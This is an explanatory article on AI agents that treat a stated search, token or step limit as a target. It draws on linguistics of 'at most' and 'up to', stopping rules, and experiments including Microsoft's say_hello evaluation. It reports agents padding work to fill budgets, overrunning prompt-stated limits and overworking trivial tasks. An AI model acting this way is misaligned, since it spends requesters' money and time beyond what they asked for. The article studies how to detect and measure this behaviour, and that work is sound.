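# Parkinson's law in AI agents: when a stated limit is treated as a target

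## Parkinson's law and what it means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it ends the task. Suppose a user asks an agent what year a certain bridge opened and says it may make at most 20 searches. The fourth search finds the year on a page from the bridge's operator. The agent makes 16 more searches, which turn up the same year or nothing useful, before answering. The answer is right and the agent kept to the limit, but four-fifths of its searches were unnecessary.

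Each of those searches is a tool call, which is one use of a function outside the model. The model cannot reach the web by itself, so it writes a request, and the program around it, called the harness, runs the search and returns the result. The harness also counts the calls and can end the run. Providers measure and bill the text that goes through the model in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

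A limit of twenty searches is far more than an agent needs to find the year a bridge was built. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in its search tool documentation that a query about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparisons and research on several entities can take ten or more. Users often cannot tell beforehand which kind of question they have, so they set a limit high enough for the harder kind, which gives an easy question many more searches than it needs.

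### The essay of 1955

Parkinson's law comes from a satirical essay that the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) published in *The Economist*. The essay opens with the remark that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Parkinson illustrates this with an elderly lady who has a free day and one postcard to send to her niece. She spends an hour finding the card, another hunting for her spectacles, an hour and a quarter writing, and twenty minutes deciding whether to take an umbrella to the postbox. Parkinson adds that a busy man would have done it all in three minutes.

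He offered this as a commonplace, and most of the essay is about the growth of government offices. *The Economist* printed it just after a Royal Commission had reported on the British civil service. Parkinson gave the name "law" to a different claim, that the number of officials rises whatever happens to the amount of work. He pointed out that the Admiralty had 2,000 officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928, although the navy had lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships in that time. He then used a mock formula to put the growth of any such staff at between 5.17 and 6.56 per cent a year, whether or not they have work to do. This second claim depends on officials wanting subordinates and making work for each other, so it doesn't apply to a single agent with a search limit.

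In *Revisiting Parkinson's Law*, the writer Cal Newport calls the two claims the personal and organizational versions, and credits Tim Ferriss's book *The 4-Hour Workweek* (2007) with popularizing the personal one. Readers had begun to take the joke seriously well before that. *Parkinson's Law and an Ironic Rhetoric of Management* (Sebestyén, 2022) describes how management writers came to cite Parkinson as an authority on office life without acknowledging the satire. The sentence about work and time began as an observation that people found true to life, and the evidence for it was an invented example about a postcard. Psychologists later tested it on people who had more time than a task needed. For AI agents, it is only a convenient name for a pattern, and only experiments on agents can show how common that pattern is.

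The comparison is also imperfect because the lady knows she has all day, whereas an agent can take its search limit into account only if the instructions or a message from the harness state it.

### What counts as filling

Filling here means using more of a resource than the work needs because of a stated limit. The resource may be searches, steps, tokens, money or words.

How much the work needs is partly a matter of judgement. A fifth search, to confirm the year of the bridge on a second site, is ordinary diligence, and a sixth may be too if a great deal depends on the date, but sixteen searches are hard to defend. The word "because" in the definition means that the same agent with the same question would have stopped sooner under a lower limit. A single log isn't enough to establish this, especially since an agent's token use can vary widely between runs. In a 2026 study of coding agents,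 Bai and colleagues found up to thirtyfold differences in token use between runs of the same task.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a fairly clear case in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) two-step questions and a search tool rigged to return irrelevant paragraphs. When asked separately about each result, the models called it useless at least 97 per cent of the time. Yet when the prompt included a budget of eight actions and a running count, the models gave between 51 and 79 per cent of their answers on the last action. With a budget of sixteen, the answers moved to the sixteenth action. The agents made roughly twice as many tool calls and got no more questions right.

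### Four behaviours that can look the same

If a log shows 20 searches under a limit of 20, the agent may have expanded its work to fill the limit, but there are several other possible explanations. The table uses the search limit from the opening case.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Filling | The agent finds the answer at the fourth search and makes 16 more because the user allowed 20. |
| Running out | The question needs about 30 searches, and the harness ends the run at 20. |
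| Overrunning | The user asks for at most 20 searches, and the agent makes 23. |
| Ignoring the limit | The agent makes 19 searches, and would make 19 under a limit of 10 or of 100. |
| Overworking with no stated limit | Nobody mentions a number, and the agent searches until the harness stops it at 20. |

Running out is the most innocent of these, since the work needed more than the limit allowed. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repair short faulty programs under a cap of 1,532 tokens, without telling it about the cap. The cap ended 253 of 544 runs, and the share of runs that produced a working repair fell from 73.5 per cent without the cap to 53.5 per cent with it. The agent could not have been stretching its work to fill the cap, because it did not know there was one. The drop of 20 percentage points is about 109 of the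 544 runs, so on this comparison fewer than half of the stopped runs would have ended in a repair if the agent had been free to go on. The harness refused any new call that might have passed the cap, so a run could end for lack of budget with tokens still unused, which could mislead anyone reading the logs.

Overrunning is easier to spot, at least when the log shows the limit next to the amount used. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, did not reliably keep to a reasoning budget specified in the prompt. Overrunning and filling can occur together. If an agent aims for 500 words because the request said "up to 500", and writes 530, it has treated the limit as a target and also exceeded it.

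An agent that ignores its limit does what it would have done anyway, so its total may fall above or below the limit. In another part of the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the prompt stated the budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it. The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, compared with 10,088 when the prompt gave no budget. Most of the 9,281 average came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they hit a hidden safety cap of 40,000 tokens. In those runs, at least, the stated budget did not stop the agent.

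An agent can also use far less than its limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an agent built on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. The paper describes this agent as unaware of how much budget it had left, so the figures show a fixed habit more than disregard of an instruction. With a limit of 15, an agent that always makes about 14 searches would appear to be using up nearly all of its budget on purpose.

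Overworking without a stated limit is the most likely of the four to mislead, because its log can be identical to that of an agent filling a stated limit. Zhang and colleagues also ran their agents with a prompt that did not mention the eight-action budget, and most still searched until the harness stopped them. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. The fault lay in its stopping rule, the condition on which an agent ends its work. The prompt contained no limit that could have caused the fault or been changed to fix it.

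### Stated and enforced limits

These cases differ in whether the agent knew about the limit and whether anything enforced it. A stated limit is one the agent knows about from its instructions or from messages during the run. An enforced limit is one at which the harness ends the run or refuses further calls. Many experiments and products use limits that are both stated and enforced, which makes their results hard to interpret. If an agent uses its whole allowance under such a limit, it may have treated the limit as a target, or the harness may have cut it off.

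When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget in their experiment, they raised both the stated number and the enforced one. An agent that searches until something stops it would also have made more calls with sixteen actions available, whatever its prompt said. The timing of the answers is therefore better evidence that agents fill the budget. Agents that knew the budget saved their answer for the last permitted action, which an agent that didn't know the budget could have done only by luck.

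Nabi and colleagues tested the effect of stating a budget separately from the effect of enforcing it. Their agent worked with no budget, with a budget that the prompt stated but nobody enforced, with a budget that the harness enforced but the prompt didn't mention, and with a budget that was both stated and enforced. The statement began "This task has a total budget of" and gave the number of tokens. Because any extra sentence can change what a model does, they added a fifth condition to isolate the effect of mentioning the budget. In it, the harness enforced the cap and the prompt included an unrelated sentence of similar length.

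Commercial services offer both kinds of limit, under names that do not always make the difference plain:

- Anthropic enforces a setting called `max_uses` on its search tool. A search beyond the limit returns an error in place of results, so an agent that did not know about the limit may learn of it at that moment.
- OpenAI has a setting called `max_tool_calls`, and its documentation promises that the service will ignore any further attempt to call a built-in tool. A separate setting, `max_output_tokens`, puts an upper bound on the tokens of a response, including those the model spends on reasoning.
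- Anthropic's *Task budgets* work through the agent's knowledge of the number. The company calls this token budget "advisory". The model sees a running countdown and is supposed to use it to set priorities and finish in good order.

A limit described as enforced may not hold, so it is worth checking. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's deep research models complains that a run completed more than 100 searches with the limit set to 5. This is one person's report and may have an innocent explanation, but anyone who read that log as showing how an agent behaves under an enforced limit would have been wrong.

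A model does not always use all of a large allowance. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to the setting that caps a model's internal reasoning, warns developers that Claude may not use the whole budget, especially above 32,000 tokens.

### What filling costs

The 16 needless searches cost 16 cents in search fees, at the $10 per 1,000 searches that Anthropic charged in 2025, according to C# Corner's *Web Search Now Available on the Anthropic API*. Token charges are extra, and they grow faster than the number of searches because the model rereads the earlier results each time it chooses its next action. If every search adds *r* tokens of text and all of it stays in context, an agent that answers after *n* searches has read *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of results in total. At 2,000 tokens per search, that is 20,000 tokens for 4 searches and 420,000 for 20, so five times the searching means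 21 times the reading. Providers may charge less for text they have recently processed, and some harnesses discard old results, but each unneeded call still adds to the bill.

Delay also grows, since an agent that searches step by step has to wait for each result before continuing. Treating a word limit as a target wastes the reader's time. A person who asks for a summary of "up to 500 words" on a matter that needs 150 gets 350 words of repetition and qualification, and has to read them to find out they were unnecessary.

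Extra work can also spoil an already good result. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested models on simple mathematics with different allowances for reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best with the smallest allowance tested, 128 tokens, scoring 90 per cent. Beyond about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, models often contradicted their earlier reasoning and replaced correct steps with plausible wrong ones. The study covers 2025 models on easy problems, and its finding concerns long reasoning in general, whether or not a stated limit caused it. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested search agents on four sets of questions at four budget levels and also concludes that a bigger budget is not always better.

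A worse result is the least certain of these harms. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt that stated the budget and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong raised the success rate of all four open models they tested, because it got them to answer before time ran out. They point out that waiting for the deadline does not lower the success rate when calls are free and the deadline is known, though it does use up every call.

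## Telling a ceiling from a quota or an estimate

Whether the 16 extra searches for the bridge were a waste depends on what the user meant by "at most 20". A number in a request can be a ceiling, a quota or an estimate. A ceiling is an amount the agent must not exceed but need not reach. A quota is an amount the requester wants the agent to reach. An estimate is the requester's guess at how much the work will need, and it may be too high or too low.

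Three questions help to tell whether the requester meant a ceiling, a quota or an estimate. Would the requester lose anything if the agent did the job equally well with less? Is the unused part worth something to them? Would they raise the number if the job turned out to need more?

| Reading | Does the requester lose anything if the agent uses less? | Is the unused part worth something? | Would the requester raise the number? |
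|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No | Yes, as money or time saved | Perhaps, for a good reason |
| Quota | Yes | Less than the use of it | Depends on whether more is welcome |
| Estimate | No | Usually | Yes, since it was only a guess |

The words "equally well" matter because if an agent stops after two searches and gives the wrong year, the user is harmed by the wrong answer, not by the 18 unused searches. The question about raising the number mainly separates a ceiling from an estimate. A person who was guessing will usually accept a better figure, while a person with a fixed sum to spend may refuse. An agent can seldom ask anyone these questions during a run, so it has to infer the likely answers from the purpose of the request.

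### Four requests

A request for a summary of "up to 500 words" normally sets a ceiling. If 150 words cover the subject, the reader loses nothing if the summary stops there. Whether 600 would be acceptable depends on the reason for the limit. A web form with a fixed box can't take more than 500, but a colleague who just wanted something short may not mind. In some settings the same wording is closer to a quota. A student who hands in 150 words for an essay of "up to 500" will probably lose marks, because the examiner chose the length to fit a certain amount of argument.

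"About 500 words" sets a rough minimum as well as a rough maximum. An editor filling a gap on a page can use neither 150 words nor 1,500, so the editor's number is a quota with some tolerance. Someone who asks for "about 500 words" on the causes of a power cut may only be guessing how much there is to say, and would be content with 300 if 300 covered it. An agent that can't tell which kind of request it has should stay fairly near 500 as long as it has useful detail to add. If it runs out, a shorter text with a line of explanation is better than padding.

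"Spend two hours on this" is the hardest of the four to interpret. A client who will pay a consultant for at most two hours has set a ceiling. A music teacher who tells a pupil to spend two hours on a piece has set a quota, because the practice is the point. A manager who says it to a new employee may be offering an estimate, so that the employee doesn't rush the work or spend a week on it. When the instruction goes to an AI agent, the requester may be picturing two hours of a person's work, which the agent might finish in ten minutes. If the agent then looked for another 110 minutes of things to do, it would have mistaken an estimate for a quota.

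The task "find as many bugs as $50 buys" has no natural end, because the agent can never be sure that it has found the last bug. The requester has already decided that they would rather have the bugs than the money. If the agent leaves $20 unspent, the requester probably goes without whatever bugs it would have found with that money. The $50 is therefore both a quota and a ceiling, and the agent should spend exactly that much. It still has to spend the money on looking for bugs, and running the same test forty times would use up the $50 without serving that purpose.

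### What "at most" and "up to" imply

The wording of a request gives some evidence of what the requester meant. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. In his example, someone asks how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned prison, even though the speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest. Grice called this kind of implication a conversational implicature. It arises because listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the conversation requires and keeping to what is relevant.

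An agent allowed up to 20 searches to find one date might infer that the user mentioned 20 because the number is relevant to the job, and therefore that the user expects a long search. This is one way to mistake a ceiling for a quota.

Grice's account also contains a good argument against treating a stated limit as a target. He applied his principles to practical help as well as talk, with the example of two people mending a car. If one of them needs four screws, they expect the other to hand over four, "rather than two or six". If the first person had added that the box held 20 screws and the helper could use any of them, the car would still need four. Grice was less certain that giving too much information breaks a rule of conversation, since it might only waste time, but he noted that the excess can mislead people, who may look for a point in it.

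A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, which helps to separate it from the literal meaning of a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who adds that he does not mean to imply any doubt about what he sees. Similarly, a user can consistently say "You may make at most 20 searches, and fewer is fine", whereas "You must make at least 20 searches, and fewer is fine" is a contradiction. So if "at most 20" suggests that the user wants 20, that suggestion is not part of what the words mean.

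Geurts and Nouwen (2007), in *At Least et al*, work out what the words do mean. On their analysis, someone who says "You may have at most two beers" gives permission to have two or fewer and forbids more. With a limit of *n*, the two parts are:

allowed(*n*) and not allowed(more than *n*)

Neither part obliges the drinker to reach *n*. They contrast this with "You must have at least two beers", which obliges the drinker to have two and allows more. That is a quota, which English words differently from a ceiling.

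However, the phrase "at most" does draw attention to the number. Geurts and Nouwen told Dutch speakers that Beryl had three sherries and asked what followed. Of 29 people, 92 per cent agreed that she had fewer than five. But 78 per cent of 41 people rejected the conclusion that she had at most four, although the two conclusions are arithmetically the same. Geurts and Nouwen explain that "at most four" presents four as a real possibility, which is odd when everyone knows the number was three. A reader told "at most 20" could go from thinking that 20 is possible to thinking that the user expects 20. But Geurts and Nouwen also observe that "at most" has a negative mood. "Mildred had at most five sodas, and that's a lot" sounds strange, whereas "maybe five sodas, and that's a lot" is fine. The phrase therefore suits a user who wants few searches better than one who wants many.

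The meaning of "up to" changes with the kind of sentence. Qing's *Up to n* starts from an observation by the linguist Dominique Blok. Someone who hears that "up to 100 people will attend my wedding" expects a number close to 100, while "at most 100 people" creates no such expectation. But "You are allowed to borrow up to 100 books" permits any number from 0 to 100.

Qing argues that "up to 100" covers a range whose lower end the listener has to guess. For a forecast, a narrow range near 100 tells the listener more, but a speaker who isn't sure of the number needs some room for error, so the listener assumes a range fairly close to 100. For a permission, a wider range tells the listener more because it permits more things, and a speaker with authority over the matter runs no risk of being wrong, so the listener takes the lower end to be zero.

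On this account, "you may make up to 20 searches" sets a ceiling, and "this should take up to 20 searches" gives an estimate not far below 20. A bare "summary, up to 500 words" has no verb to show which is meant. The person asking for the summary has authority over its length, which favours reading the phrase as a ceiling, but a reader could still take it as an estimate and write nearly 500 words.

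People overlook "up to" in at least one commercial setting. *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) reports a study for the US Federal Trade Commission based on 360 interviews in shopping malls. One group saw an advertisement for windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Asked how much the advertisement had promised, 45.6 per cent answered 47 per cent with no qualification, and 26.3 per cent kept the "up to". In a second group, which saw the same advertisement without "up to", 58.3 per cent answered 47 per cent, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The groups' estimates of what the average customer would save were also almost identical, at 37.1 and 38.2 per cent. A claim about savings is a forecast, so the result fits Qing's account of forecasts, but it does not show that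 people would drop "up to" from a permission.

In an estimate, "at most" signals that the speaker doesn't know the exact figure. In an example from *A "de-Fregean" semantics*, a flight attendant alarms a passenger by announcing that the plane has at most six emergency exits. *Two kinds of modified numerals* (Nouwen 2010) finds that this signal disappears in permissions. A speaker who tells Jasper that he is allowed to invite "maximally 50 friends" may know the exact limit. A user who tells an agent that a job will need at most 20 searches is therefore admitting to a guess, but one who allows at most 20 may have a definite budget.

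Linguists disagree about how firm the upper limit of "up to" is. Nouwen puts "up to" in the same class as "at most", and judges that a speaker who allows John to bring up to 10 friends can't sensibly add "but more is fine too". Schwarz, Buccola and Hamilton, in *Two types of class B numeral modifiers*, reply that the two expressions differ in several ways. Blok treats the upper limit of "up to" as an implicature, which a speaker can cancel. Experiments in English and Greek by McNabb, Alexandropoulou and colleagues (2019), in *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers*, support that view, because speakers could cancel the upper limit of "up to" but not that of "at most". A user worried that an agent will exceed a limit therefore has some reason to prefer "at most". In a permission, neither phrase requires the agent to reach the number.

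### When to stop under a ceiling

A ceiling sets only the point where an agent must stop, so the agent needs another way to decide whether to stop sooner. The usual answer in economics is to continue while the expected benefit of the next step outweighs its drawbacks. The benefit is the improvement in the result, as the requester would value it. The drawbacks include fees, waiting, and anything extra the requester will have to read. The ceiling matters only if the agent reaches it while further steps would still be worthwhile.

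Suppose an agent's first step is worth 24 cents, each later step is worth a fifth less than the one before it, and every step costs 2 cents. Step 12 is worth 2.06 cents, just above its cost, and step 13 is worth 1.65 cents. The agent should therefore stop after 12 steps, whether the ceiling is 20 or 100. Under a ceiling of 8 it has to stop at 8, although the next four steps would each have been worth more than they cost.

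The total worth of the first *N* steps is $1.20 × (1 − 0.8^*N*), which gives these results:

| Steps taken | Total worth | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1.00 | $0.16 | $0.84 |
| 12 | $1.12 | $0.24 | $0.88 |
| 20 | $1.19 | $0.40 | $0.79 |
| 100 | $1.20 | $2.00 | −$0.80 |

A ceiling of 8 steps costs the requester about 4 cents compared with the best stopping point. An agent that uses all of a 20-step ceiling wastes about 9 cents. Using all of a 100-step ceiling wastes far more, because the last 88 steps cost $1.76 and add only 8 cents of worth. A generous ceiling can therefore be expensive, but only if the agent doesn't know when to stop.

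If the agent treats steps as free, the same rule makes it run to the ceiling every time, because even step 100, worth far less than a millionth of a cent, is worth more than nothing. Such an agent may have understood that the number was a ceiling but misjudged what a step costs. Training that doesn't penalize extra steps could produce this mistake.

Real steps rarely lose their value so evenly. If each step in the example were worth only 2 per cent less than the one before, the first 134 steps would be worthwhile, and an agent with a ceiling of 100 would be right to use them all. On such a job, a log showing 100 steps out of 100 is consistent with good judgement.

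Steps also depend on each other. An agent may have to search for an archive, open its catalogue and then request a document, and the first two steps produce nothing the requester can use. If the document has an even chance of adding 50 cents of value, the three steps have a combined expected value of 25 cents and cost 6 cents. An agent that considered only the immediate return on the first step would give up too early. Agents should compare the cost of the whole sequence with what it might yield, and drop it when new results make it look worse.

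### The limit as information about the job

This rule ignores the size of the ceiling until the agent reaches it, which can look like discarding evidence, because people usually choose a limit with the size of the job in mind. Someone who has run many similar jobs may allow 100 calls because the last few needed 60 or 80, and an agent that has only just read the request knows much less about the job than that person. A contractor given a budget of $100,000 for what looked like a day's work would rightly suspect that the task was bigger than it looked.

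Bayes' rule shows how much an agent can infer from a limit. Suppose that jobs of a certain type need 5, 20 or 80 calls, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the expected need is 24.5 calls. The agent then learns that the requester set a limit of 100. Requesters seldom set so high a limit for the smallest jobs, so suppose the probability of a limit of 100 is 0.05 for a job that needs 5 calls, 0.5 for one that needs 20, and 0.45 for one that needs 80. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of the limit, then dividing each product by their sum, 0.265, gives the revised probabilities.

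| Calls needed | Starting probability | Probability of a limit of 100 | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.34 |

The expected need rises from 24.5 to about 39 calls, a large enough change that it should affect how the agent plans. The agent might begin with a broader search, or hesitate before accepting the first plausible answer. But 39 is still far below the limit of 100. Even if the limit had made the agent certain that it faced the largest type of job, the expected need would have been only 80, because people who set ceilings tend to leave a margin above what they expect the work to take.

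How much an agent can infer from the limit also depends on how the requester chose it. If an operator puts a limit of 100 on every task as a precaution, the limit is equally probable for all three types of job, and the expected need stays at 24.5. An agent often can't tell a considered limit from a default one, which is a reason to give the number less weight than in the example.

Once the work has begun, the agent has better evidence of the job's size than the limit, which the requester chose before seeing any results. Suppose that by the fifth call the agent has found what looks like a complete answer, and that this happens in 90 per cent of jobs that need 5 calls and in 3 per cent of larger ones. The probability that the job needed only 5 calls then rises from 9 per cent to 76 per cent. If the answer also passes an independent check that is equally good at telling the two cases apart,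 the probability rises to 99 per cent. These observations outweigh the limit of 100 because each favours the smallest job by a factor of 30, while the limit favoured the larger jobs by a factor of 9 or 10.

The results can also justify continuing. If the first five calls turn up three conflicting dates, the agent has good reason to make more, and it would have the same reason if the limit were 30.

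A requester who sets a high limit may also care a great deal about the answer, which would make each step worth more. That is a fair inference, but it changes little in the earlier example, where doubling the value of every step moves the stopping point from 12 steps to 15. For the hundredth step to be worth the 2 cents it costs, the $0.30 in the formula would have to be about $98 million.

### When using everything is right

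Sometimes the requester wants the agent to use the full amount, as in the search for bugs on a $50 budget. Similarly, a client that hires a security firm for 40 hours of attempts to break into its network is paying for the search as well as the findings. If the firm stops after finding one hole on the first morning, the client learns nothing about any others. A report that the firm found no more holes in 40 hours is also useful.

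A test of an agent's best performance is similar. Researchers who want to know how many problems it can solve with 100 calls have already set the money aside, so an unused call has no value to them. If the agent is unsure of its answer, it should keep checking. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where calls were free, was partly this kind of test. If a test also scored agents on cost, using every call would be a fault.

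Some methods require a quota. A researcher who orders 1,000 simulated runs to measure how often a machine fails needs all 1,000. If the agent stops at 400 because the result already looks clear, the estimate will be less precise, and it may also be biased because the decision to stop depended on the results so far.

In 2026, some technology companies created a cruder kind of quota when they began to judge staff by how many tokens they used. According to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use, and some of them left agents running for hours to raise their totals. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very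 healthy’*, Amazon staff reportedly ran trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. These employees were right to treat the number as a target, because using more tokens improved their position whether or not the company got anything useful for the money.

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then set a ceiling of $1,500 per employee per month. An Uber engineer who gets a month's work done for $400 saves the company $1,100. By his own account, Huang would be alarmed if an Nvidia engineer left the same share of a $250,000 allowance unused.

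## How to test whether an agent fills its limit

A log shows what an agent did under one limit, but not whether the limit caused it. To find out, a tester has to change the limit and keep everything else the same. The tester chooses tasks that need a known amount of work, then runs the agent on them with no stated limit and with stated limits at several multiples of that amount. The tester repeats every run and compares both the amount used and the quality of the results.

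Two numbers describe the amount used. The fill ratio is the amount used divided by the limit, so an agent that makes 18 searches under a limit of 20 has a fill ratio of 0.9. The limit elasticity is the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in the limit, on the same task. If an agent uses *U*1 under a limit of *L*1 and *U*2 under a limit of *L*2, its elasticity between those limits is:

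ln(*U*2/*U*1) / ln(*L*2/*L*1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences, so a rise from 20 to 40 counts the same as a rise from 40 to 80. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the limit doubles use and leaves the fill ratio unchanged. At 0, the limit doesn't affect use, so doubling it halves the fill ratio. At 0.5, doubling the limit raises use by about 41 per cent.

### Three invented cases

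The agents in this table are invented. The filler and the steady agent have a task that needs 10 tool calls, and the interrupted agent has one that needs 30.

| Agent | Limit | Calls used | Fill ratio | Elasticity since the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | |
| | 80 | 66 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Steady agent | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | |
| | 40 | 12.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Interrupted agent | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | |
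| | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| | 80 | 30 | 0.38 | 0 |

The filler's use grows 3.67 times when its limit grows fourfold, and ln(3.67)/ln(4) is 0.94. The task still needs only 10 calls, so the filler could have answered the question without the 48 calls it adds at the higher limit. Under both limits, the steady agent makes about two more calls than it needs. It may be a little too careful, but a lower limit would fix that only by cutting the agent off.

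The interrupted agent needs 30 calls, so the limit of 20 cuts it short. This gives it the highest fill ratio in the table and an elasticity of 0.58 between limits of 20 and 40. Once the limit exceeds 30, the agent makes its 30 calls and stops, so its elasticity between 40 and 80 is zero. A tester who tried only 20 and 40 would mistake the interruption for a moderate case of filling.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* reports a similar pattern in real agents. A search agent built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no running count of its budget, averaged 22.77 searches per question with a limit of 30, 28.88 with a limit of 50 and 29.93 with a limit of 100. The elasticity is 0.47 between limits of 30 and 50, and 0.05 between 50 and 100. The agent reached the limit on 42.8 per cent of questions when it was 30, but on only 2.6 per cent when it was 100. The early rise therefore seems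 to come from work that the lower limit had cut short. The rise tapers off gradually because some questions need more searches than others, so each increase in the limit lets the agent finish a few more of them.

The cases also show why a high fill ratio in a log isn't enough to prove that an agent fills its limit. The interrupted agent had a ratio of 1 because its task was too big for the limit. If a requester who knows the work well sets a limit of 10 for a task that needs 9, an agent that does the job perfectly will have a ratio of 0.9. A low ratio doesn't prove that an agent isn't filling, either. If a task needs 4 calls and an agent makes 12 because it was told it could have 20, its fill ratio is only 0.6, but two-thirds of its calls were unnecessary.

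### Choosing the tasks

The need is the smallest amount of work that is enough to get a correct result and check it reasonably. The surest way to know the need is to build the task. Zhang and colleagues gave each question its own set of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts, so they knew whether each search had helped. A tester could also hide one date in a collection of 50 documents, or plant three faults in a working program.

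Guessing what a task needs from how hard it looks is much less reliable. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 coding problems that experts had rated by how long a professional developer would take. They found that 6.7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1 per cent of those rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

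The agent should be able to solve the test tasks most of the time. If a task is beyond it, no amount of work is enough, so there is no required amount to compare its use with. A test full of such tasks would mostly measure how readily the agent gives up. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

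It also helps to include both tasks with an obvious end, such as creating a file, and tasks where the agent must judge when it has enough information, such as answering a research question. An agent that stops promptly after creating a file may still use every search it is allowed when writing a report.

### Running the agent with no stated limit

The runs without a stated limit show how much the agent uses when it has no target. The harness still needs a safety cap to stop runs that never end, but the prompt should not mention it, and the tester should count how many runs reach it. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a quarter of the runs without a budget reached the hidden cap, so the average for all the runs without a budget understates what the agent would have used without the cap.

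If the agent uses much more than the task needs in these runs, it overworks even without a limit. Microsoft has measured this with a very small task called say_hello. The team that tests the coding agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, used it as a quick check that the whole system was working. The prompt is "Add HELLO to HELLO.txt". The agent starts in an empty folder, and two automatic checks confirm that the file exists and contains the word. The team ran the task 50,974 times on 30 models over six months.

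In VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026), the task is to create a file containing five letters, and all the models pass most of the time. The most direct solution is a single tool call that creates the file. To estimate how many tokens the task needs, the team took the passing runs that used only this call and averaged the ones with the fewest output tokens, which are the tokens a model writes as opposed to those it reads. The result was roughly 50, including the text of the call. The most economical model averaged 55 output tokens over all its runs. A small model, identified only as "mini" and Model-AB, averaged 3,676, or about 74 times the minimum.

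The prompt contained no limit that could have encouraged this behaviour. Under a limit of 4,000 output tokens, the same behaviour would have given Model-AB an average fill ratio of 0.92.

In the team's logs, sixteen models drew up a checklist or read internal state before acting in at least half of their runs. One model listed the contents of the empty folder in 96 per cent of its runs, and another nearly always used a tool meant for editing existing files. Five models never went straight to creating the file. Larger models did not consistently do more unnecessary work. In one family, the larger model averaged 160 output tokens and a smaller one averaged 485.

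Some of this depends on what the team counts as unnecessary. The prompt already described what was in the folder, so the team treats checking it again as redundant, although a cautious person might still check. The team also acknowledges that planning and exploring can prevent serious mistakes on longer jobs. The test covers one trivial task, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Microsoft does not name the models. It is still good evidence that models can do far more work than a task needs even when they see no limit.

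The results also show that a tester should record more than one resource. Model-B created the file directly in 73 per cent of its passing runs, but it belonged to a group that averaged between 400 and 1,000 output tokens. Model-Y never created the file directly, yet it averaged fewer than 150. A tester who counted only tool calls would miss Model-B's higher token use. VS Code also recommends logging the order of the tool calls, because a count of four does not show that the agent planned, listed the folder and searched it before creating the file.

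### Stating the limits

The limits should be multiples of what the task needs, because 20 calls is twice what a 10-call task needs but only two-thirds of what a 30-call task needs. For a 10-call task, limits of 20, 40 and 80 would be reasonable. The lowest limit should be high enough that few runs without a stated limit exceeded it. Otherwise the tester will measure interrupted work, as in the third invented case.

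A tester should change only the number in the prompt between runs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that cutting a coding task's full specification down to a short account of what the user wanted raised Kimi K3's spending by 29.7 per cent on average. If a tester had made that cut while doubling a limit, the agent would have appeared to have an elasticity of 0.38, even if it had ignored the limit.

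### Repeating the runs

Bai and colleagues ran every problem four times with each model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A tester who runs an agent once at a limit of 20 and once at 40 could therefore see its use double by chance and calculate an elasticity of 1.

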